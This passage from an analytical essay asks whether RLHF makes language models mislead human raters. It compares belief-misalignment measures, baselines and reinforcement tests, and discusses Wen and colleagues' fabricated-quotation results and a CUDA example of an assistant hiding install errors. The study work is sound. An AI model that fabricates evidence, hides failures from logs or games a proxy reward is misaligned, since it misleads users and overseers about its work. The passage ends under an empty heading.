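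They compared belief misalignment with an older measure, "deceptive regret", which adds up how much the listener's beliefs change from message to message in any direction, so it has the same weakness as Skyrms's quantity of information. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with deceptive regret and 0.61 with a count of false statements. With so few dialogues, the gap between the first two could well be due to chance.

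Belief misalignment measures movement relative to the truth, but it uses the plain distance between belief and truth, which isn't a proper score. Suppose a seller's claims are right half the time, and a listener who started at 50% becomes 95% sure of each one. The distance is 0.05 for the true claims and 0.95 for the false ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as before. The score therefore shows no harm, even though the listener is now almost certain of claims that are right only half the time. On the log measure, the average loss is 1.2 bits.

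The sign of the effect can also change with the measure, as the invented example shows. For raters who keep the old reading, the trained policy's answers reduce the average gap from 0.500 to 0.485. These raters are slightly helped as measured by belief misalignment, but slightly harmed as measured by the log and Brier scores.

This matters more once the score becomes a training target. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to lower the score in the house-selling task, and it reached 0.11, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. A model can lower such a score by saying fewer false things, but also by making the listener more certain of any claim that is more likely true than not.

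Two other features make the published scores hard to interpret. Dividing by the number of messages gives a seller who takes ten messages to create a false belief half the score of one who creates the same belief in five. The published scores run from 0 to 1, while the raw score can be negative. If the rescaling were linear over the whole possible range, 0.5 would mean no change, and the reported average of 0.41 would mean that listeners' beliefs had moved slightly towards the truth.

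Comparisons between models are safer, and they show mixed results for instruction tuning, which includes RLHF or similar methods. In the house-selling task, the score of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after instruction tuning. In a task where a nutritionist encourages a patient to live healthily, the score of the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 0.44 to 0.13.

Studies of manipulation often measure whether beliefs moved toward the model's goal rather than toward the truth. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts how many participants strengthened a belief that fitted the goal, or flipped from one that opposed it, and compares the odds of these changes with those in a group that used no AI. Such counts don't measure how much each belief changed. They also can't identify a misleading signal unless the experimenter knows whether the goal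 was to make people believe something false.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) records beliefs in more detail. Before and after a conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed a statement and, separately, how confident they were in that belief. For a checkable statement, the first rating could serve as a credence, but the low end of its scale means both "strongly disagree" and "definitely false". None of the formulas above includes the second rating.

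*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares how firmly a model commits to an answer with how strongly it reports believing that answer. The comparison doesn't include a receiver, so it can't show that anyone was misled.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses the measure closest to the log shift, although its receiver is a language model under pressure from a user who endorses a false answer. The paper subtracts the log probability of the false answer from that of the true one and measures how much the difference changes under this pressure.

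A margin of this kind would be useful when human raters start from different credences. In the invented example, the reference policy is 1.75 times as likely to sound persuasive when it is right as when it is wrong, so a rater who correctly interprets a persuasive answer multiplies the odds on it by 1.75. If the answer is wrong, a rater who starts at 50% is misled up to 63.6%, and one who starts at 90% is misled up to 94%. The first rater moves more than three times as far in percentage points because the second has less room to move. The margin is unaffected by this difference, and by that measure both move 0.81 bits away from the truth.

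## Is the model before preference training an honest baseline?

The model before preference training is a good baseline for measuring what training changed, but it is not an honest one. The false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, rises from 41% to 65% after training, but this doesn't show how raters would have done with no answer or with a model that argued fairly.

The invented example from the previous section shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Half of each policy's answers are right, and raters accept an answer whenever it sounds persuasive. Out of 1,000 answers from the reference policy, raters correctly accept 350 and correctly reject 300, so 65% of their verdicts are right. Out of 1,000 from the trained policy, they correctly accept 375 and correctly reject 175, so 55% are right.

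### Five baselines

| Baseline | Right verdicts with the baseline | Effect of the trained policy (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| No signal: the rater sees no answer | 50% | +5 points |
| The reference policy | 65% | −10 points |
| Full disclosure: the rater learns the true state | 100% | −45 points |
| The most informative message the sender could have sent | 100% | −45 points |
| A model trained on true correctness | 53% or 70%, on figures given below | +2 or −15 points |

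The trained policy therefore harms raters compared with the reference policy or full disclosure, but helps them slightly compared with no signal. These results don't conflict because they use different baselines.

Skyrms used full disclosure as the baseline when he asked whether a signal benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. This is a harsh standard, because any source that is ever wrong falls short of it. The reference policy "harms" raters by 35 points against this baseline. Using no signal as the baseline is lenient, because a sender who withholds most of what it could tell the receiver still counts as helpful.

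Even with the baseline fixed, the result depends on the measure. For raters who haven't adapted to the trained policy, its answers are slightly worse than no answer on the log score, but the raters' verdicts improve by five points.

### The best message the sender could have sent

The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares a message with the other messages that were available to the sender. Roughly, a message is deceptive if another one would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, message m is deceptive in state s if some available message n gives s a probability above zero and

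beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (beliefs that give s no probability)

for some p below 1. In other words, the beliefs after m are the beliefs after n with some pure error mixed in.

Suppose the trained policy gives a wrong answer that sounds persuasive. A rater who has adapted to this policy is 46.4% sure that the answer is wrong, but would have been 58.3% sure if it had sounded unpersuasive. The persuasive version is deceptive because the rater's actual belief is a mixture of that more accurate belief, with a weight of about 80%, and certainty that the answer is right, with a weight of about 20%. If the policy had always chosen the version that gave the rater the more accurate belief, all its right answers would have sounded persuasive and all its wrong ones unpersuasive. Every verdict would then have been right, which gives the 100% in the table.

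A right answer can also be deceptive under this definition. If it sounds unpersuasive, an adapted rater is 41.7% sure that it is right, but would have been 53.6% sure if it had sounded persuasive. In total, 450 of the trained policy's 1,000 answers are deceptive, compared with 350 of the reference policy's. Most people wouldn't call a badly argued right answer deceptive. Sobel distinguishes deception, which concerns only beliefs, from "bluffs", which are deceptions that benefit the sender. Skyrms's definition requires the sender to benefit, so it is closer to Sobel's idea of a bluff.

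Sobel gives no special status to the receiver's prior beliefs or to silence. Suppose the street performer in the shell game turns over an empty cup himself. For Fallis and Lewis, this isn't misleading, because it improves the passer-by's beliefs. On Sobel's definition, it is deceptive if the performer could have turned over the cup with the ball instead.

The definition also protects a sender whom the receiver ignores. That receiver can't be deceived, because no other message would have changed anything. For example, a rater who spends the full three minutes on the passage and never looks at the argument may still choose the wrong option, but the model hasn't deceived that rater. If the baseline were full disclosure, the same rater would count as harmed.

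With a language model, it is hard to decide which messages were available. The model can produce any text, including a plain statement of the right option, and if the rater would believe that statement, this baseline becomes full disclosure. A narrower set is more useful. For example, an experimenter could keep the wrong option fixed, draw 20 arguments for it from the trained policy, and find the one that leaves raters closest to the truth. One group of raters should choose that argument and another should measure its effect, because the argument with the best of 20 noisy averages will usually look better than it is.

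Another problem is that Sobel's sender observes the state, which the QuALITY policy couldn't do on most training questions. It therefore couldn't identify which of its possible messages was the informative one.

### The case for the reference policy

The reference policy makes it easier to answer a narrower question, whether RLHF makes raters accept more wrong answers. It has the same size and format as the trained policy and answers the same questions, and raters judge both without knowing which is which. If they accept more of the trained policy's wrong answers than the reference policy's, RLHF is the likely cause. Raters who saw no answer would differ in several ways at once, because they would have less to read, more time for the passage, and no claim to agree or disagree with.

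Another advantage is that developers already have the reference policy, because RLHF starts from it, so the comparison requires only raters' time. Training a separate model on true correctness requires a gold label for every training question, and developers often use RLHF because they don't have those labels.

None of this requires the reference policy to be honest. Training reinforced misleading answers if they became more common or more effective, even if the model already misled people before training.

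The reference policy is not a fully stable baseline. Wen and colleagues used the same reference policy for both question-answering runs, but its false-acceptance rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The gap could be due to chance. It could also arise because each rate covers only the questions that both policies got wrong, so the questions used to measure the reference policy depend partly on the trained policy.

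### What the reference policy had already learned

RLHF didn't introduce fabricated evidence. As Wen and colleagues found, the reference policy was already a fabricator, just an unconvincing one.

The policy's choice of option also gave raters very little information, since the critics who reran the experiment found that it chose B for 88.5% of questions. If each option was right half the time and the policy was right about 52% of the time, B was right in only about 51% of the cases where the policy chose it. A fixed habit of choosing B isn't a lie, but an honest sender's signals are supposed to depend on the state (here, which option is right), and the policy's barely did.

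The arguments that the reference policy imitated give another reason to doubt that it is an honest baseline. Wen and colleagues trained it on 531 examples from the experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where people debated QuALITY questions in front of a judge who couldn't read the story. Most of the participants were competitive student debaters. Each question had one right and one wrong option, which the experimenters randomly assigned to the two debaters. Debaters' scores depended on the judge's final probability for their assigned option, so a debater with the wrong option did best by convincing the judge that it was right.

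Michael and colleagues also tested consultancy, a version with a single debater who was assigned the wrong option half the time. They designed it as a worst case for RLHF, in which one unreliable expert tries to persuade a person who can't check the facts. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In consultancies with human debaters, 52% of the judges' errors occurred because the debater obscured the relevant evidence.

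The source material included arguments for assigned wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues don't report whether they removed these arguments. Either way, the reference policy learned from advocates, who present the evidence for one side. If the arguments for wrong answers were kept, it also learned from skilled attempts to make a falsehood convincing.

Imitation could also explain the made-up quotations. In the debates, the software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. Wen and colleagues' appendix table doesn't list the passage among the inputs for the imitation stage, though the table may not list every input. If the model saw little or none of the passage at that stage, imitating the debaters would have taught it to invent quotations, because it had to produce them from a text it couldn't see.

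The programming reference policy is a more plausible honest baseline. It was trained to imitate correct solutions to 2,148 APPS problems, and nobody wrote those solutions to defend a wrong answer. Its wrong programs look more like ordinary mistakes.

Judging how misleading the question-answering reference policy was overall requires knowing what raters would have done without it. Michael and colleagues recorded a no-signal baseline by asking judges for their credences before the debaters wrote anything. In 91% of debates, these were between 45% and 55%. But those judges hadn't seen the story, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage, and readers who spend a few minutes with a difficult passage can do worse than guessing. Michael and colleagues drew their questions from a hard subset of QuALITY, made up of questions that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the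 story.

Here is what two possible no-signal rates would imply for the task-specific run, in which false acceptance rose from 41% to 65%.

| Raters who would choose the wrong option from the passage alone | Effect of the reference policy | Effect of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +11 points | +35 points |
| 50% | −9 points | +15 points |

The change due to training is 24 points in both rows. But in the upper row the reference policy was already misleading raters, while in the lower row its clumsy arguments for the wrong option helped raters reject that option.

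### Training the same model to be right

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. The question-answering model earned a reward only if it chose the right option, and the programming model only if its program passed every unit test. Raters then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions for each task.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than it had under the original rewards. This helps rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning makes any model's errors more convincing, regardless of what it rewards. The models also improved when the reward was accurate, which is some evidence that the training code worked.

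The sample is small for measuring false acceptance, which is calculated only from wrong answers. If about 60 of the 160 answers were wrong, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of more than six percentage points.

For the questions, the control also made two changes at once, rewarding the right choice and no longer rewarding the argument. Wen and colleagues note that the resulting explanations were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure", which counts as rejection. Weak arguments, rather than more truthful ones, may therefore explain why raters accepted fewer wrong answers.

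A model like that could be right more often and still leave raters with worse verdicts. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is right 70% of the time but sounds persuasive on only 50% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, raters who accept only persuasive ones will correctly accept 350 and correctly reject 180, so 53% of their verdicts will be right, compared with 55% for the trained policy. But 66% of this model's unpersuasive answers are right, so raters who learned this would accept everything and be right 70% of the time. The table of baselines gives both results, 53% and 70%.

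The programming control isolates the effect of the reward much better. A program comes with no separate argument, and both versions of the reward were based on unit tests. The main difference was that the original policy had to pass only the two easiest tests, while the control had to pass all of them. Wen and colleagues found that raters of the control's programs became more confident and better calibrated. This is evidence that the weak reward caused the misleading programs.

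A fairer control for the questions would still reward the argument. For instance, it could reward the right option and give extra credit for an argument that a judge with the full passage and unlimited time considers sound. Rewarding only the right option doesn't make the model's arguments honest, because the model isn't penalized for supporting a right answer with a made-up quotation.

### A theorem about looking better than you are

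*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a policy that inflates its apparent performance, and the definition explicitly depends on a reference policy. The paper considers feedback under partial observation, where the policy observes everything that happened but the person giving feedback sees only part of it. The person forms beliefs about the hidden part and judges the policy's work by the value they expect it to have.

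Each outcome therefore has a true value and an apparent value. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is the *overestimation error*, and if it is lower, the difference is the *underestimation error*. Averaging over everything that a policy does gives

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error and true value are both lower, meaning that it has given up true value to be underestimated less.

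In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a graphics-card driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The user sees only a log. The assistant can install CUDA normally or add an instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation fails and the messages are discarded, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver.

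The outcomes have these true values:

- CUDA works: 11
- The assistant stops after installing the driver: 1
- CUDA fails and the log shows it: −4
- CUDA fails and the assistant hides it: −5

Suppose CUDA works half the time, and a user who sees no mention of it in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. The user values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Installing normally has an average value of 3.5, both true and apparent. Hiding errors has a lower true value of 3 (the average of 11 and −5) but a higher apparent value of 4.5 (the average of 11 and −2). RLHF favours apparent value, so with these payoffs it selects the policy that hides errors unless the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6.

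Too much suspicion from the user can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA works only 10% of the time, so stopping after the driver is best, and the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping now has an apparent value of −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt, though it will probably fail, because it proves that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

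Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can go wrong in only two ways in their model, deceptive inflation and overjustification. They assume that what happens fully determines what the person sees, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons to learn from. A policy that has the highest apparent value but isn't truly optimal must then show one or both relative to any truly optimal policy that doesn't have the highest apparent value.

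The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly optimal policy, so by the equation above, its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation because its apparent value is also higher, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification because its true value is also lower.

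The theorem's comparison policy is the truly optimal policy, not the model before RLHF. The definitions allow any reference policy, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose RLHF improves a model's true value a little and its apparent value a lot. People may simply be underestimating the model less because its good work has become easier to recognise, which is neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification.

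In the CUDA example, whether the policy that hides errors shows deceptive inflation depends on what the assistant did before training.

| Reference policy | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Does hiding errors show deceptive inflation relative to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA normally (truly optimal) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 0 | Yes, although the true value is 2 points higher |
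| Already hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | No, nothing has changed |

The last row shows the danger of treating the reference policy as honest. An assistant that hides errors both before and after RLHF would pass the test, even though the user overestimates its work by 1.5 points on average.

The persuasive-answer example can also support either conclusion. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and raters value every answer they accept at 1 and every answer they reject at 0. Apparent value is then the approval rate, which rises from 55% under the reference policy to 70% under the trained policy. Overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, which rises from 20% to 32.5%. The trained policy therefore shows deceptive inflation relative to the reference policy.

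Raters would approve 75% of the answers from a policy that is always right and sounds persuasive 75% of the time, as the trained policy does when it is right. The trained policy has more overestimation but a lower apparent value, so it doesn't show deceptive inflation relative to this truly optimal policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to the policy with the highest apparent value, because the trained policy in the example doesn't win that much approval.

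The result changes again if raters adapt and apparent value is based on their credences, as in Lang and colleagues' definitions, rather than their verdicts. Adapted raters know how often each kind of answer is right, so on average they correctly value each policy's answers at exactly 50%. The trained policy's apparent value is then no higher than the reference policy's, so it shows no deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues make the same point about a person who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, a case they call unrealistic.

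## What does the model gain from a false acceptance, and who loses?

If a language model gains anything from a false acceptance, it gains reward, and only during training. Reward plays the role that fitness plays in evolution, in that it explains why a behaviour spreads. A firefly whose false signal attracts more prey leaves more offspring that send the same signal. Likewise, when an output scores highly, the training algorithm makes similar outputs more frequent.

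Fallis and Lewis count a benefit to the sender's genes as a benefit to the sender, even if the individual sender is no better off, because a signal can spread by helping the sender's relatives. In a language model, the counterpart of the gene is the tendency to produce a certain kind of output.

### A test that an accident can pass

Skyrms measured the sender's benefit against what the sender would have received if the receiver had known the true state. Fallis and Lewis object that a misleading signal can benefit the sender by this measure even while the signal is dying out. Their example has two equally likely states and three acts. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

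| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| State 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

In state 1, the sender sends signal A three-quarters of the time and signal C the rest. In state 2, it sends A three-eighths of the time, B three-eighths and C a quarter. A receiver who gets A should think state 1 twice as likely as state 2 and choose act 1. The sender sends B only in state 2, so a receiver who gets B chooses act 2. C is equally common in both states, so a receiver who gets it learns nothing about the state and chooses act 3, the safe option.

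Suppose the sender sends A in state 2. The signal is misleading because it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/2 to 1/3. It is also deceptive by Skyrms's definition, because the sender gets 4 and the receiver gets 0, whereas they would have got 0 and 10 if the receiver had known the state.

But C would have earned the sender 12 without misleading anyone. The average payoff in state 2 is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5, and A earns only 4. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, a signal that earns less than the average becomes rarer, so A becomes rarer in state 2. Its use there could be a mistake that selection hasn't yet removed.

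The sender's whole strategy earns 8.3 on average, compared with 6 for always revealing the state and 12 for always sending the same signal. Switching to it would therefore help a sender that used to reveal everything but hurt one that used to reveal nothing.

Skyrms's test can also miss deception. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 5, but the sender would have earned 10 if the receiver had known the truth. The sender can't reveal the state because it has only two signals for three states. The average payoff in that state is 2.9, so the misleading signal spreads even though Skyrms's test doesn't classify it as deceptive.

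### Testing for reinforcement in RLHF

For an animal, a biologist has to estimate fitness. In RLHF the reward is a recorded number, so an experimenter can test directly whether training reinforces a misleading output. For each prompt, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence compares the new policy's probabilities with the old policy's, and β sets how strongly the difference is penalized. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this the mathematical core of RLHF. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring output.

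*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy with the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't increase the total. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, gives

log (new probability) = log (old probability) + r/β + a constant

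where r is the output's reward. Therefore

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs for that prompt. An output gains probability only if exp(r/β) is greater than Z, or equivalently, if its reward r is greater than β log Z. This threshold lies between the reference policy's mean reward and the highest reward, and moves toward the highest as β shrinks.

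Z cancels out when comparing two outputs for the same prompt. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds between them by exp(2), or about 7.4. (Some papers define β the other way up, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

The formula is closely related to Fallis and Lewis's test. If payoffs stay fixed, running the replicator dynamics for time 1/β produces exactly this policy. The average reward rises as the dynamics run, so an output whose reward is above the initial average can still end up rarer than it began.

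Here is an invented example with β = 0.1. The two cases differ only in the reward for right answers.

| Kind of output | Share before | Case 1: reward | Case 1: share after | Case 2: reward | Case 2: share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 0.4 | 37% | 0.7 | 92% |
| Wrong, with convincing quotations | 20% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 6% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 40% | 0.3 | 13% | 0.3 | 2% |
| Threshold, β log Z | | 0.41 | | 0.62 | |

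In case 1, training reinforces the convincing wrong answer. The right answer becomes slightly rarer, although its reward is above the initial mean of 0.38. In case 2, the convincing wrong answer gets the same reward of 0.5 as in case 1 but nearly disappears, because the right answer gets more. If a reward model that classified the convincing answer as wrong would have given it 0.1, the answer passes Skyrms's test in both cases. The answer passes the reinforcement test only in case 1.

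The missing passages that Chandna and colleagues found affect what the model gains, because a reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't reliably give right answers the higher reward they have in case 2.

The test is more useful for kinds of output than for exact texts, which almost never recur. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies it this way, tracking how training changes the expected rate at which a model endorses a user's false belief. A kind of output becomes more common if its average value of exp(r/β) is higher than that of the other outputs, even if its average reward is lower. Suppose half of a model's outputs are honest and all score 0.5. The other half are misleading, and half of those score 0.7 while the rest score 0.1. The misleading outputs average 0.4, but with β = 0.1 their share rises from 50% to 79%, because the exponential gives much more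 weight to the ones that score 0.7.

An experimenter can calculate these predictions without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighted them by the exponential of their reward. In a study of deception, this method would show whether the reward favours misleading outputs. To find out whether training reinforced those outputs, the experimenter would compare how often they appear before and after training.

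### Where training departs from the formula

Real training only approximates the best policy. Wen and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which samples outputs, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps, so it can't directly reinforce an output it never samples. Even a policy that achieves nearly the best value can differ from the best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that a policy's shortfall from the best value equals β times its KL divergence from the best policy. With β = 0.1, a shortfall of just 0.01 is compatible with one kind of output being about 20 percentage points more or less common than the formula predicts.

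The penalty may also change during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β to keep the divergence near a target. This moves the threshold, so the same output can be above it at one stage and below it at another.

Some developers also reset the reference policy to the partly trained model. In theory, k rounds of training with penalty β, with a reset between rounds, should give the same policy as one round with penalty β/k, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, reports that the two methods matched in the reward model's scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

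The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a single network answers them all. Rewarding confident language on questions where the model is right can also make it sound more confident where it is wrong. A misleading answer could then become more common without earning a high reward itself. Comparing how often it appears before and after training would reveal the increase but not the cause.

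### The receiver that pays and the receiver that is wrong

In the mating game, the female that the display misleads also gives the male his payoff. The experiment by Wen and colleagues separates these roles, because an automatic proxy (either a reward model or two easy unit tests) supplied the reward during training. The raters judged the answers only after training had ended, so their mistakes did not reinforce any of the model's behavior.

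The study therefore has evidence of benefit with one receiver, the proxy, and of false acceptance by another, the human evaluators. Wen and colleagues emphasise this difference, arguing that misleading people is harder than exploiting the proxy, because the policy never receives people's verdicts during training. They also argue that it is more harmful, because people can reject a bad output if they spot it.

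One possible link is through the past verdicts used to train a reward model. If arguments misled the people who gave those verdicts, the reward model may have learned to score similar arguments highly, and the policy then gains from the earlier mistakes. But people or GPT-4 wrote the arguments used to train the task-specific reward model, so any deception in that data came from a different sender. How closely a proxy's scores match people's judgments is a separate empirical question.

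Even with a single receiver, reinforcement wouldn't prove that an output spread *because* it misled. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Natural selection favoured hearts for the pumping, so pumping is their function and the noise is a side effect. Artiga and Paternotte count something as deceptive only if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it. A fabricated quotation might mislead raters but earn its reward just by making the answer longer, in which case misleading them would be a side effect.

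Their account also distinguishes the first appearance of a misleading behaviour from its later spread. They imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal, and they call this a collective error because the behaviour's effect doesn't yet explain why it exists. The reference policy's invented quotations may be similar. The same kind of quotation could become deceptive after RLHF if training had favoured it because it misled the source of the reward.

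An experimenter could edit the answers to test whether the same feature raises the reward and persuades raters. They could take a wrong answer that raters accept and replace its fabricated quotation with harmless text of the same length. If the reward falls below the threshold and raters stop accepting the answer, the quotation is responsible for both effects. It would also help to compare rewards with changes in raters' credences across many wrong answers. The correlation of 0.59 between the two-test rule and the programming raters doesn't settle the question, because it includes correct programs, which both tend to accept.

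A more direct test would use the raters' verdicts as the reward for further training. One group of raters would judge the answers normally, and another would learn the right option before judging. If convincing wrong answers spread only when the first group supplies the reward, then the raters' mistakes are reinforcing them. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users who received false booking confirmations also supplied the training feedback.

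Developers can also reinforce a whole policy by choosing which model to release. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use crowdsourced ratings to evaluate and advertise models, and that developers who spot-check answers can make the same mistakes as raters. If false acceptances raise a model's rating and the developer releases it for that reason, the raters' errors have helped the policy spread. This corresponds to Fallis and Lewis's comparison of full strategies, but nobody used the verdicts in this experiment to choose a model for release.

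### Whose losses count

Skyrms's definition also requires a loss to the receiver, and the people involved in RLHF can have different interests. Wen and colleagues paid their raters less for wrong verdicts than for right ones, so the raters had a financial interest in judging correctly. With a flat fee, the raters would have lost no money by making the same mistakes, even though the answers would have misled them just as much.

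False acceptances make it harder for the developer to tell whether the model has improved, but higher approval may also help the developer sell the model. A user who relies on a wrong program loses when it fails, and has no influence on the reward if all the feedback comes from paid raters.

Whether any of these people has lost also depends on what their outcome is compared with. Fallis and Lewis avoid the problem by not requiring a loss. Artiga and Paternotte don't require the sender to benefit either. They point out that people tell lies that help or harm either side, in any combination. They also discuss Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with a male called Nikkie and then limped only when Nikkie was nearby. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it seems deceptive, though nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by holding back.

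The model's reward is enough to explain why misleading answers spread, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model also needs to know how much people lose from those answers. The experimenter should report the loss separately for the rater, the developer and the user, because in a single total, a gain to the developer could offset a large loss to users.

### When misleading signals are part of a fair arrangement

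Martínez (2019) objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that functional definitions can count signals as deceptive even when they are part of a fair arrangement. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly building a channel from states to acts, and argues that a single signal can't be judged apart from that channel.

His example is a game from Skyrms's book, which Fallis and Lewis illustrate with an imaginary species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability. The male can't see which type a female is, and has to choose where to mate. The female's payoff comes first.

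| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In the arrangement that is best for females, terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and males take both to the beach. Females then average 10 and males 8.67. In the arrangement that is best for males, they can tell these two types apart, so females average 4.67 and males 10.

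Martínez considers the point halfway between, where females average 7.33 and males 9.33. Terrestrial females signal "beach" 70% of the time and "land" otherwise. Amphibious females signal "beach" 30% of the time and "water" otherwise, and aquatic females always signal "water". Males go wherever the signal indicates.

When an amphibious female sends "beach", the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.30, while his probability that she is terrestrial rises to 0.70. His Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 0.98. The signal is therefore misleading under both Skyrms's rule and Fallis and Lewis's. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2, and his is 8 instead of 10, so the signal counts as deception under Skyrms's definition. Yet someone trying to be fair to both sexes could have designed this arrangement.

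The objection is stronger against Fallis and Lewis than Martínez makes it. In the arrangement that is best for females, the "beach" signal only rules out the aquatic type, so by their rule it isn't misleading at all. Their definition can't serve as a measure of exploitation, because under it the compromise involves deception but the arrangement that favours the sender most does not.

However, the compromise isn't stable. An amphibious female earns 10 from "beach" and only 4.4 on average, so the signal passes the reinforcement test and becomes more common. The same happens among terrestrial females, until the population reaches the arrangement best for females. Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium produces the compromise, so something else would have to keep the females from abandoning it.

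The compromise doesn't require misleading signals either. Females could reveal their type every time, and males could take 70% of the terrestrial ones and 30% of the amphibious ones to the beach. Everyone's average payoff would be the same, but the males would know each female's type. Whether payoffs are fair is a separate question from whether beliefs are accurate, and deception can reasonably be defined in terms of beliefs.

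*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of Martínez's analysis but keeps the word "deceptive". It distinguishes signals optimised to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from signals optimised to control the decision. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against buying face masks during a shortage, so that doctors can have them. The advice might lead to the best overall use of masks while giving people a false idea of how to avoid disease.

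One commenter below the essay replies that the agency would lose credibility and so have less influence next time. Another argues that deceivers depend on honest speakers, whose usual way of talking rewards listeners for taking words literally. The second argument fits the fabricated quotations, since the raters had no special convention for reading the trained policy's quotations as possibly invented.

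### Simplified answers

A simplified answer that raters prefer can be a real case of the cooperation Martínez describes. Suppose a cook in a mountain town, where water boils at 95°C, asks a model what temperature water boils at, and it answers "100°C". Raters prefer this answer to a longer one about air pressure, so training reinforces it. If the game's states are exact temperatures, the answer moves the cook's credence away from the truth. It is then deceptive under Fallis and Lewis's definition, given that it is no accident. It is not deceptive under Skyrms's definition if the cook only wants to make pasta and loses nothing.

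Merging states that call for the same act removes the problem for the pasta cook, who would add the pasta at a rolling boil either way. Someone preserving food in jars needs a longer boiling time at that altitude, so 95°C and 100°C must stay separate states for that person. The simplified answer could make the preserved food unsafe, but raters who had only pasta in mind would have reinforced that answer for both users.

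An experimenter can check whether a preference for simplicity depends on a false belief by telling raters, before they choose, what the short answer leaves out and what the user plans to do. If they still prefer the short answer for the pasta cook, its reward doesn't depend on misleading them. They would presumably reject it for the person filling jars, as Wen and colleagues' raters would presumably have rejected the open-access answer if they had known its statistics were invented. The check works less well for flattery, which people may prefer even when they know it is false.

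## Must the model know that its answer is wrong?

Definitions of deception drawn from biology don't require the deceiver to know anything. Passionflowers mimic the eggs of *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plant, and the butterflies avoid laying where they see eggs. Artiga and Paternotte count this as deception, although a flower has no beliefs, because the mimicry's function is to misinform, and it succeeds. By the same test, a capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near is mistaken rather than deceptive. Alarm calls exist because they are right often enough, so their function isn't to misinform.

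When a language model argues for a wrong answer, people usually want to know whether it had the right one. If it did, it looks like a liar, but if it never had the right answer, it looks more like a student bluffing through an exam. The question-answering policy trained by Wen and colleagues mostly didn't have the right answer, because it usually received too little of the passage to settle the question.

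### What the definitions ask for

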